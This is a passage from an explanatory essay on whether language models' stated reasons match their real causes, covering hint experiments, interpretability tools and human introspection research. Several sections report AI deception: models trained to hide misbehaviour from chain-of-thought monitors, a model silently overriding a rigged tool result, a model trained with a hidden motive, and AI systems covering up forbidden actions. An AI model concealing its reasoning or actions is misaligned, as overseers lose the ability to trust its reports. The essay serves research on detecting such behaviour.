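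The smaller and larger versions of Tulu-2, a fairly old model, passed this test only 12 and 14 percent of the time when they judged whether short messages were positive or negative. Even a perfect explanation wouldn't have scored very high. Doi and colleagues also blanked out every word in turn to find the one with the largest effect on the model's confidence. On a sample of 1,000 texts, removing that word changed the verdict in only 34 percent of cases for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger, so it seems that no single word decided the verdict in most texts.

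The lender that refuses people for high debts or a new job would have the same problem, because its model could correctly name the applicant's debts and still fail the test. A passed test is therefore better evidence than a failed one. It shows that the stated reason made a difference, though other factors may have too.

### What Barez and colleagues ask of a chain

No test covers everything that people want from an explanation, so Barez and colleagues break faithfulness down into four requirements:

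- **Causal relevance:** each step affects the answer. If you can replace a step with its opposite and get the same answer, it fails.
- **Causal dependence:** the answer comes from the stated reasoning and not from an ulterior motive.
- **Completeness:** the chain discloses every critical factor, though not every internal calculation.
- **Soundness:** the reasoning meets the relevant standards, such as those of logic or law.

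In one example, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 in the next line without comment. The final answer is right, but it doesn't follow from the written steps. There is also evidence from networks' internal computations that a model may describe one method of addition while partly using another.

The soundness requirement doesn't seem to belong with the others. If a model refuses the applicant because of an unsound argument about her debts, and its chain sets out that argument, then the chain faithfully explains a bad decision. Barez and colleagues write that soundness isn't strictly required, since a model can reason incorrectly, but then call the four requirements jointly necessary. It would be clearer to treat soundness as part of what makes a chain a good justification.

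They also wanted to know how many researchers rely on chains as explanations. They collected 1,000 papers about chain of thought, dated April 2024 to June 2025, and had GPT-4o classify the claims in each. In 21.7 percent, the paper's method or its argument for safety would fail if the chains were unfaithful. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers, and in autonomous systems, at 14 of 37. In law and finance it was 3 of 13.

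The overall figure is fairly stable, but the figures for smaller groups are less reliable. An earlier version of the paper (2025) counted 244 of 1,000 overall and 17 of 27 for autonomous systems. A paper can also be right to rely on chains of thought in this way, if they are faithful for its task. The survey measures how many researchers have taken this risk, whether or not the chains misled them.

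### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, think the hint experiments have made chains look worse than they are. A network does many calculations at once, and a chain is a short text, so the chain has to leave some out. They think a chain that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete without misdescribing what the model did. They repeated the usual experiment on three small models, and as in earlier experiments, most of the relevant chains (at least 80 percent) didn't mention the hint. They then examined those chains more closely.

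Researchers replaced each chain of reasoning with three dots and asked the model for the answer again. In many settings the answer changed more than 20 percent of the time, and in one, 60 percent of the time, so at least some of these chains influenced the answer.

Next they had the models write many chains for each question. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one chain in 16 would mention it came close to 90 percent for one of Google's Gemma models, though it stayed below 50 percent for the other two. Zaman and Srivastava see this as a sign that the hint was part of the reasoning all along and that a single chain often has no room for it. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13 percent of its chains, purely at random, would do about as well:

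1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

They reply that random mentions should also accumulate for other kinds of hint, but mentions of hints hidden in metadata or visual marks hardly increased. But a model that almost never mentions those hints would produce the same flat result. In any case, the applicant receives only one chain of reasoning, not 16.

Their best evidence comes from mixing questions and chains. Some invented numbers for the branch manager's note show how this works:

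| Is the note in the file? | Chain the model is given | Chance it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| No | Written without the note | 20% |
| Yes | Written without the note | 30% |
| No | Written after reading the note | 55% |

Adding the note while keeping the old chain raises the chance of refusal by 10 points, which is the note's direct effect. Leaving the note out but supplying the chain the model wrote with the note present raises the chance by 35 points, which is the note's indirect effect. When Zaman and Srivastava ran this test with the professor's hint, using only chains that didn't mention it, they found a clear indirect effect for all three models on every task. They got similar results in several settings with two larger models.

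So these chains did influence the decisions, and the researchers who dismissed them as decoration were wrong. But this hardly helps the applicant. The note led the model to write the gloomy paragraph about her debts, and that paragraph is persuasive enough to cause a refusal even when the note is removed. Omitting the note from the chain matters more than omitting a bit of arithmetic, because she might have got the loan if the note had never been there. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't prove the rest of a chain false. But if the omitted factor changed the decision, the chain leaves out what the applicant most needs to know.

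### When a model can't do without the chain

Most of the hints in these experiments are very simple. A model can read that a professor favours answer A and pick A without any reasoning, so there is no particular reason for the hint to appear in its chain of thought. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, published in August 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examines what happens when the hint takes some reasoning to use.

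METR gave three models maths problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were puzzles. One was a programmer's note stating that the expected answer was the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. If a model got a problem right, it must have used the clue. METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model could not have used the clue without writing something down. It found three in which the model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed its main steps.

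In another test, a second model read the problem, the chain and the answer, but not the clue, and judged whether there had been one. It correctly identified 99.3 percent of the runs that used a clue and 96.2 percent of those that didn't. It did almost as well when the clues were so easy that the first model needed no chain to use them, perhaps because a chain that reaches the answer to a hard problem without solving it looks suspicious.

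METR's standard suits someone watching for misconduct. A chain passes if it shows the main steps, even if it gives a false source for them. In one of METR's illustrations, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model attributes the numbers to a dream before calculating 23. This chain would alert an inspector, but a loan applicant needs to know the true source. METR also used a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, which they otherwise tended to ignore.

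The planted errors point in the same direction. Jia and Mu got these results with Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google:

| Questions | Correct with no interference | Planted error led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The harder a task is for the model, the more its answer depends on its written reasoning. Jia and Mu's first comparison wasn't quite fair, because it used altered numbers in the maths problems and misleading sentences in the others, so they tried both kinds of error on both kinds of task. Misleading sentences caused wrong answers in only 6.5 percent of the maths problems, while altered numbers caused them in 64.5 percent of the hardest arithmetic, so difficulty matters far more than the type of error. A second small model showed the same pattern.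 A third, specially trained in reasoning, carried errors through to its answers much less often.

This helps anyone who wants to catch a model planning something complicated, but it helps less with loans. A capable model can probably decide on a simple loan file without written reasoning, and it needs none to react to a surname or a postcode. The influences that an applicant has most reason to fear may therefore be the ones that a model can use without writing them down. If a lender thinks to check for the influence of a surname, it can change the surname and run the model again, which works whether or not the written reasoning is faithful.

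### Training models to give their real reasons

Some researchers try to stop models from bypassing the chain of thought when they answer. To teach a model to take its answer from the chain, Wang and colleagues train it on chains that argue for a different answer, questions with misleading additions, and chains whose question is missing. Then, when the model is about to answer, they block its access to the question. Their method improved faithfulness scores by an average of 37 percent relative to the best rival methods, across three models and four sets of questions. Accuracy remained competitive, and some of the gain carried over to sets of questions that the models hadn't trained on.

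The block is incomplete because the model can still use the numbers it computed while writing the chain, when it had access to the question. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and count it as influence through the chain. But a postcode could then affect the answer through those numbers without appearing in any sentence. Jia, Benton and Easley used similar barriers only during training. They report that shortcuts were more visible in their models' chains, such as repairing a faulty program by simply listing the expected test outputs.

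Doi and colleagues instead train the model on example explanations that are likely to be faithful. They build these from the most influential word in each text, which they find by blanking out words in turn. On the positive-or-negative task, the larger Tulu-2 model's score for naming the decisive word rose from 14.0 to 25.5 percent, and its score for rewriting a text to reverse its own verdict rose from 30.3 to 59.5 percent. Training in one style of explanation also helped with the others, and there were signs of improvement on new tasks. But on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the larger model's score for rewriting fell from 24.3 to 19.2 percent.

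A more direct approach is to reward the model for disclosure. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) insert a word into a question and see whether the answer changes. For example, when Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, the model says that Jordan wants to be helpful. When the word "secretly" is inserted, the model may say instead that Jordan wants to take the credit. The model earns a reward if its explanation mentions the inserted word when the word changed its answer, or leaves the word out when it didn't. A model therefore can't do well by mentioning everything, as it could in the ordinary hint experiment.

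Cheah and colleagues measure the correlation between what influenced the model and what it mentioned, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Two models with about 8 billion parameters each started near zero and reached as much as 0.664. On sets of questions they hadn't trained on, the best score was 0.691. Ordinary training with labelled examples was less useful. It taught the models to predict which words would change their answers, but they still didn't mention those words in their explanations.

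The choice of reward matters a lot. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers penalised a model whenever its chain of thought revealed misbehaviour. The model learned to write innocent-looking chains but kept misbehaving. Cheah and colleagues avoid this problem because their reward depends on what changed the answer. They also checked that the models weren't just copying the question.

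However, the models improved little, if at all, at disclosing kinds of influence they weren't trained on. After training on inserted words, the Llama model became slightly better at disclosing the influence of a user's stated opinion, but the Qwen model did not. Training on opinions didn't help either model with inserted words. A lender that trained its model to disclose the influence of a stray word in a file might therefore still not learn that a branch manager's note had affected the decision.

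## Can the causes of a decision be found inside a neural network?

If a language model's written reasoning omits the branch manager's note, the lender can still look for the note's influence in the model's activations, the numbers the network computes between reading the file and writing "Refuse". The lender can copy all of these numbers, change any of them and rerun the rest of the network, which nobody can do with a loan officer's brain. But a large model computes thousands of numbers for every word at each of its many layers, or stages of processing, and none of them has a label. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the numbers represent and how the network uses them.

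### Information a network has but doesn't use

Suppose the lender wants to know whether its network takes age into account. The lender can collect the network's activations for thousands of files and fit a small model, called a probe, to predict each applicant's age from those activations. If the probe works on new files, the activations contain information about age.

A network may not use the information a probe finds in it. Suppose one unit copies the applicant's age, but every connection leading out of that unit has a weight of zero. A probe will read the age perfectly, yet the decision would be the same whatever the unit contained. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) built a simple network to demonstrate this problem in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, and concluded that probes can't measure what causes a network's output. The problem also arises in networks that weren't contrived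 to show it, because a file that states someone's age will leave traces of it in the activations just from being read. Only an intervention on the activations themselves can show whether age affects the decision.

### Swapping one sum for another

Geiger and colleagues start from a guess about the steps a network follows. In their example, a network takes three numbers and outputs the total, and the guess is that it adds the first two numbers and then adds the third to the result. To test this, a researcher would:

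- run the network on 4, 5 and 6, and copy the activations at the place that supposedly holds the first sum;
- run it on 1, 2 and 3, but overwrite the activations at that place with the copy;
- compare the output with what the guess predicts.

Without the swap, the second run outputs 6. If the guess is right, the swap replaces 1 + 2 = 3 with 4 + 5 = 9, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention.

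An output of 12 is weaker evidence than it looks, because other guesses predict it too:

| What the place really holds | Output after a swap from 4, 5, 6 | Output after a swap from 4, 7, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| The first number | 9 | 9 |
| First + second | 12 | 14 |
| First + third | 12 | 15 |
| Second + third | 12 | 17 |
| The whole total | 15 | 20 |

Each number in 4, 5, 6 is 3 higher than its counterpart in 1, 2, 3, so replacing any two of them raises the total by 6. With 4, 7, 9 instead, each of the three pairs changes the total by a different amount, so the swap can distinguish them. Geiger and colleagues therefore ask for a match on every pair of inputs, which for three single digits means a million pairs. If the network passes, and also passes similar tests for the place that holds the third number, the guess is a causal abstraction of the network.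 Each quantity in the simpler account then corresponds to a part of the network, and changing either one always has the same effect on the output.

For larger networks, researchers test a sample of swaps and report the share in which the network gives the predicted output. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats this share as a measure of how faithful the account is to the network.

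Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on a harder problem, in which a model labels whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". One network, based on a language model called BERT, labeled 88.5 percent of new cases correctly, while a simpler network got 46.3 percent. A logician might compare the corresponding phrases first and then combine the results. Using swaps, the researchers found that the BERT network partly worked this way, but they found no such structure in the simpler one.

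Researchers often find only a partial account of how a network reaches its decisions. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) addresses this by combining accounts that describe different steps for different inputs. When adding numbers, for example, a network might start with the first two for some inputs and the last two for others. The more inputs the combined account has to cover, the less accurate it tends to be.

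### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers need a guess before they can test it with swaps, and an attribution graph helps them find one. To build the graph, they train a second network to describe the activations as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very long list. One widely used type of network, a sparse autoencoder, might have 16,000 features, of which about a hundred are active at a time. Researchers name features by looking at the texts that activate them. One feature might respond to numbers ending in 6, for example. The graph for a particular answer shows the active features, with arrows that estimate how much each one contributed to later features and to the answer.

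In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic drew such a graph for Claude Haiku 3.5 as it added 36 and 59. They found two parallel routes. One combined the rough sizes of the two numbers to give a total near 92. The other used only the last digits, like a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The model answered 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This is a good justification, because anyone can use it to check that 95 is right, but it is false as an explanation, since neither route carried a 1. The model probably learned to describe addition from what people write about it, and separately learned to add by whatever method gave the right totals.

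The graph is an estimate, because it describes the second network, which imitates the original imperfectly. Researchers therefore check it by suppressing or strengthening features in the original and seeing whether the answer changes as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues said that their method gave them a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, most of which were far shorter than a loan file.

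### Turning activations into text

Even a good attribution graph takes an expert to read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool whose output anyone can read. It uses two copies of the language model under study. The first receives a set of activations and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The second tries to reconstruct the activations from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the first copy for text that makes the reconstruction more accurate.

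The researchers measure success as

share recovered = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean)

so 0 is no better than guessing the mean and 1 is perfect. The share was about 0.3 to 0.4 at the start of this training and reached 0.6 to 0.8.

In one case, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different number. Text generated from the model's activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that result. An attribution graph supported this, because a feature for "ends in 91", already active while the model read the question, outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's output. A user would have been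 wrong to think the answer came from the tool.

This text can be false even when the second copy rebuilds the activations well. For the refused applicant, the text "loan file, heavy debts, refusal likely" might be an excellent clue to the activations even if the manager's note produced the refusal. The second copy needs only enough information to make a good guess, and a false detail can help if it is on the right subject. In one of the paper's examples, the original passage was about Korean historical records, and the tool named a particular Korean chronicle that the passage never mentioned.

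Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from the text usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too unreliable for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly the same during training, even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore trust broad themes more than details, especially themes that recur across neighbouring words.

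The two copies could also develop a private code. In some early experiments the text turned to gibberish while reconstruction kept improving. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on another Claude model's summaries of what a model reading a passage might be thinking about. The final tool showed little sign of a code, since paraphrasing its text or translating it into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. But this initial training taught the tool to imitate plausible guesses about a model's thinking, which the researchers acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

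Like a probe, a true description of the activations wouldn't show which parts the model used. To test that, the researchers edited the tool's text. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the text indicated that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit words to mouse words, had the second copy turn both versions into activations, and added the difference between the two to the model's activations. When they made the change strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended with "mouse" or "house". But the edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd.

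The tool has been more useful for finding things to investigate. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a test on a version of Claude that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. An AI auditor discovered the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the tool and in less than 3 percent without it. The tool writes hundreds of words for each set of activations, so running it on every word of a long document would take too much computation.

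### Deleting shared concepts

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used features to study chains of thought. They had five models answer questions from four collections, once directly and once after writing a chain, and listed the features that were active in both runs at the point where the model gave its answer. Then they removed these shared features from the direct run and measured

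Δp = P(answer) − P(answer after removing the shared features)

Removing the shared features lowered the probability of the answer considerably, while removing the same number of other active features, chosen at random, had almost no effect. For Qwen3-8B on a set of logic questions, removing them had 96 percent of the effect of removing every active feature. So the concepts that are active after a chain of thought seem to drive the answer the model gives without one.

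But the amount of overlap between the two runs barely predicted how much the shared features mattered. Wang and colleagues split the cases at the median causal effect, so that half counted as having a large effect. Among cases with high overlap, the proportion was only slightly higher, at 54 percent. An auditor who used overlap to judge faithfulness would do little better than chance.

Some of the features that mattered had no counterpart in the written chain. The results also depended on the layer examined, and for Llama-3.1-8B, Δp could differ by as much as 0.3 between adjacent layers. Wang and colleagues included only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without a chain. This makes the two runs easier to compare, but it leaves out the questions on which writing the chain changed the model's answer, where we would most like to know what the chain did.

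### Scrambling the labels

A model that explains its answer afterwards might draw on whatever produced the answer, or it might make up a reason that fits. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tried to distinguish the two. As in the hint tests, a sentence told the model that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models credited the expert in at most 1.8 percent of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4 percent.

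The expert's opinion could have shaped the explanation without being mentioned in it, so Eftekharizadeh looked for a pattern in the activations that represented which option the expert had named. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted pattern accounted for about 95 percent of the relevant variation on new questions. Erasing the pattern changed the model's probabilities for the first word of its explanation. This change was only about 0.28 percent as large as the effect of naming a different option, but it was clearly above zero and larger than the effect of erasing a random pattern with similar statistical properties.

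Most of this effect didn't depend on which option the expert had named. Eftekharizadeh repeated the whole procedure with scrambled labels, so that the resulting pattern could no longer represent the expert's choice. Erasing the scrambled pattern still produced 61 to 76 percent of the original effect. The original effect is therefore weak evidence that the explanation drew on the real cause.

Eftekharizadeh proposes that researchers should always subtract the effect of such a control:

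specific effect = effect of the real pattern − effect of the matched control

The study's rules, fixed in advance, required the control to reproduce clearly less than half of the effect. None of the three main models met this standard. A fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, met it on one measure, but there the edit for the real pattern was about three times as large as the edit for the scrambled control and twelve times as large as the edit for the random one. That difference in size alone could easily have produced the larger effect.

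Failing the test doesn't prove that the explanation was independent of the expert, since the information may have reached it by an untested route. Eftekharizadeh says only that the connection is "not established", which seems right. The result is also a warning about other studies, because a researcher who had used only the random control would have reported a success.

### Training a model to explain itself

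Researchers can also use the results of such experiments as training data. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, removed a hint from a question, or swapped in activations from another input, and recorded what happened to the model's answer. They then trained a copy of the model to predict these results in words. For comparison, they trained a different model of similar size to make the same predictions. The percentages of completely correct predictions about Qwen3-8B were:

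| Model making the prediction | Swapping activations | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

Training made the model much better at predicting whether removing the hint would change its answer. Before training, it predicted a change only 8.6 percent of the time, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that its answer would change about half the time. The trained Qwen model also predicted Qwen's behaviour better than the Llama model did. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of "privileged access", meaning that a model can use its own internals to explain itself better than another model can.

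The evidence is less clear on a third task, describing what activates a feature inside Llama-3.1-8B. A trained copy of that model scored 76.2 out of 100, but its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, scored 77.0, and a version trained to follow instructions scored 77.1. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. A much larger Llama model scored 63.9, or 74.1 when it was first trained to convert the smaller model's activations into its own format. So the advantage seems to come from having similar activations, which closely related models also have.

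The hint result also has a simpler explanation. A copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by working out its own answer to the question, while Llama has to learn how another model answers. This gives the copy an advantage even if it can't observe how it reaches its answers. A person can likewise predict that she would order coffee without knowing why she prefers it to tea.

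A lender can delete the manager's note and run the model again, so it doesn't need such a prediction about the note. A trained explainer would be more useful where the experiment is slow or expensive, as long as someone checks a sample of its predictions. The explainer also can't be better than the methods that produced its training data.

### Many accounts of the same network

Even if an account of a network passes every swap test, another account may pass them too. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that many different algorithms can fit the same network, and proves a stronger result.

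A swap requires a map between the activations and the quantities in the proposed account. The first sum in an adding network might be spread over hundreds of numbers, so researchers often train the map until the swaps give the predicted outputs. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be as complicated as we like, we can match any network that performs a task correctly to *any* algorithm for that task. The proof needs a few further assumptions, which they consider reasonable, such as that no layer loses information about the input. Under these conditions, we learn nothing about how the network works by finding a match.

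They also showed that this can happen in practice. In one task, a model reads about two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and has to complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm records which person the sentence mentions again and then names the other. With a complicated enough map, the swaps gave the predicted output 100 percent of the time, even for untrained networks with random weights, which couldn't do the task. The map was also a neural network, so it was presumably doing the computation that a researcher would have credited to the model.

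One reply is to allow only simple maps. When Sutter and colleagues used linear maps, which can only form weighted sums of the activations, the match for one language model came close to perfect only after the model had learned the task, as it should in a useful test. But there is growing evidence that networks store some information in ways that a linear map can't capture, so a researcher who uses only linear maps may miss real steps in the computation. Nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

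Sutter and colleagues offer another reply to their own theorem. The map in their proof relies on perfect knowledge of the network and its activations, which they call an extreme form of overfitting. The proof doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs, which limits how far the theorem applies to ordinary research. This reply is weaker for their experiments, because they tested the trained maps on examples held back from training.

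Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more optimistic. Many researchers believe that networks mix unrelated concepts in the same neurons, the individual units that compute activations, and that a second network is needed to untangle them. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that these researchers misread the early evidence. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an older image network were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data. If this holds generally, researchers could study neurons directly and would have much less freedom to invent a map. They would still need to show what each neuron does to the output, because a neuron can respond to a familiar concept without affecting the decision.

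The objection also matters less for modest claims. If replacing some activations with those from a file without the manager's note turns the refusal into an approval, the original ones affected the decision, whichever algorithm we think the network follows. A control like Eftekharizadeh's could show whether the note's content was responsible. That might satisfy the applicant, even if nobody could explain every step from her file to the decision.

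### Two laboratories change direction

Two of the best-known teams in the field now make more modest claims. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. It now chooses problems that suit its particular skills and bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and it measures progress by testing methods on concrete tasks. The team had already published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks.

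In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, Neel Nanda named Anthropic's research on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. That research was about whether the model could recognise that it was being tested, a question researchers can study without understanding the rest of the network.

Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. It had found a complete account difficult to achieve and was making better progress on translating activations into text.

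The team also had more urgent uses for its methods. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. After AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, investigators also needed to know what led to those decisions. They could investigate an incident without explaining everything else the model does.

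Anthropic already runs monitors based on these text-producing tools, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. A lender could use such a monitor in the same limited way. If the text from the model's activations mentioned a manager's disapproval, the lender would have a reason to remove the note and run the application again. The second decision would be much better evidence than the text.

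## Do people decide for the reasons they give?

A loan officer's account of why she refused someone is harder to test than a machine's, because nobody can delete the branch manager's note from her memory and have her decide again. Psychologists have found other ways to test such accounts, and their results matter to anyone who wants an AI system to give reasons as a person would.

### Why this and not that

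*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) draws on more than 250 works, mostly from philosophy and psychology, about how people explain things to one another. When people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened instead of some alternative, which philosophers call the foil. Miller imagines a program that identifies small animals in pictures. If it labels one a spider and someone asks why not a beetle, the answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. If it labels one a fly and someone asks the same question, the answer has to cite something else, such as the number of eyes, because flies also have six legs.

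The refused applicant could get different answers in the same way. Suppose the lender approved her colleague, who differs from her only in owing 5,000 instead of 15,000, and her sister, who differs from her only in earning 40,000 instead of 30,000. If she asks why her colleague got a loan and she didn't, the answer is her debts. If she asks the same about her sister, the answer is her income. *Explainable AI* (2017) points out that this can make explaining easier, since the explainer only has to find the difference between two cases and needn't know every cause.

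### How people pick a cause

People also expect to hear only one or two of an event's many causes. In Miller's example, people say the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 "because of faulty seals" and don't mention the oxygen in the air, although the explosion needed both. They cite the seals because faulty seals are unusual, while oxygen is present at every launch. The psychologists Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski called this the abnormal conditions model.

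A cause can stand out because it is rare or because it breaks a rule. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) discusses a story by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser in which a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, and she later has none left. The department lets assistants take pens but not professors. People tend to say the professor caused the problem, though Halpern and Pearl's definition of causation counts both of them as causes. According to *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025), people also tend to name actions rather than failures to act as causes, and they judge someone more harshly for harm the person foresaw.

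Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, try to explain such choices with one calculation. In their example, Alice draws a ball from each of two boxes. The first box holds one green ball and nine black ones, and the second holds four blue and six black. She draws green and blue, and wins because both balls are coloured. The question is whether the green ball or the blue one made her win. Quillien and Lucas think people imagine other ways the round could have gone, favouring those that are likely and close to what happened, and then choose the factor that correlates best with winning across these imagined rounds.

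If we leave out closeness and imagine each round as often as it would really occur, the correlations are:

| Rule of the game | Green ball (1 in 10) | Blue ball (4 in 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Alice needs both to win | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Either one is enough | 0.36 | 0.88 |

So we should expect people to name the rarer cause when the outcome needed both, and the more common one when either was enough. Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Plural Causes*, describe this as the usual pattern in experiments. They also found that people treat a combination of causes, such as a dry season and a strong wind, as a single possible cause. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) arrives at the same pattern by asking which cause a speaker should mention to a listener who wants to control the outcome. The details are still unsettled. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning*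 (2026) tested the leading models and a new one on a more realistic situation and found shortcomings in all of them.

To explain its decisions like this, a lender's program would need to learn whom the applicant is comparing herself with, what she already knows, and which facts are unusual among applicants. It probably could. But suppose 10% of applicants have heavy debts, 40% have a new job, and the lender refuses anyone with either. By the figures in the table, the program should cite the new job as the reason for refusing an applicant with both. She wouldn't learn that the lender would have refused her for her debts alone.

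An explanation of this kind also omits whatever applies to everybody. The lender requires a score of 6 and divides debt by five for every applicant, so an explanation that compares applicants would not mention these choices, just as an explanation of a fire doesn't mention oxygen. People also like to cite acts that somebody could have controlled, so a program that imitated them would tend to attribute a refusal to the applicant's own actions.

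People are also dissatisfied with statistics alone. Miller imagines a student who asks why she got 50 percent in an exam and hears that most students got about 50 percent. She still wants to know what she did wrong. The lender's remark that its system is rarely wrong would disappoint the applicant for much the same reason.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

The explanations people like may not be faithful. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it might have mattered when asked directly. A study of 378 people and four different nightgowns also found that people favoured the right-hand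 end.

In the hint experiments on language models, researchers likewise add an influence and check whether the explanation mentions it. In another study, even closer to these experiments, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent, hoping to hear "Tide". Across eight such cues, memorising the words raised the share of expected answers from 10 to 20 percent. The students remembered the words but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

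People also credited things that had made no difference. Students read an extract from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out had no detectable effect on how strongly the extract moved readers, yet 86 percent of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact. Students who saw the description only afterwards predicted almost exactly the effect that the others reported.

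That last result is the best clue to how people explain their responses. If someone who never had the experience gives the same account of it as someone who did, the account probably doesn't come from observing one's own mind. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people work out what would plausibly have caused their response, using the same general beliefs an outsider would use. They will be right if the real cause is noticeable and plausible, but not otherwise.

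Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged limits to their studies. They had deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although they predicted what would have an effect no better than their subjects did. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The studies also couldn't rule out that people are sometimes accurate, for instance when they have practised watching their own thinking.

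Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that the shoppers may not have been responding to position. They may have compared the stockings one by one from left to right. A shopper who chose the last pair could then have described her comparisons correctly without mentioning position, which was only correlated with them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a mental process with the process itself, and that introspection should be judged only on the process. Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences in general.

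The objection may well defend the shoppers' ability to introspect, but it is less help to anyone affected by a decision. Even if position influenced the choice through a series of comparisons, many shoppers would have chosen a different pair if the order had been different. Suppose a loan officer has money for one more loan and tends to prefer whichever of several similar files she reads last. An applicant whose file she read first lost the loan because of the order, even if the officer can describe her comparisons accurately.

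### Defending a choice one didn't make

The stocking study shows that many of the 52 explanations left something out, but not which ones, because some people would have chosen the right-hand pair anyway. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individual cases. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

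People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13 percent) at the time. Even with unlimited time to choose between two quite different faces, they noticed no more than 27 percent. Including people who said in a later interview that they had noticed something, the overall total was at most 26 percent. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness.

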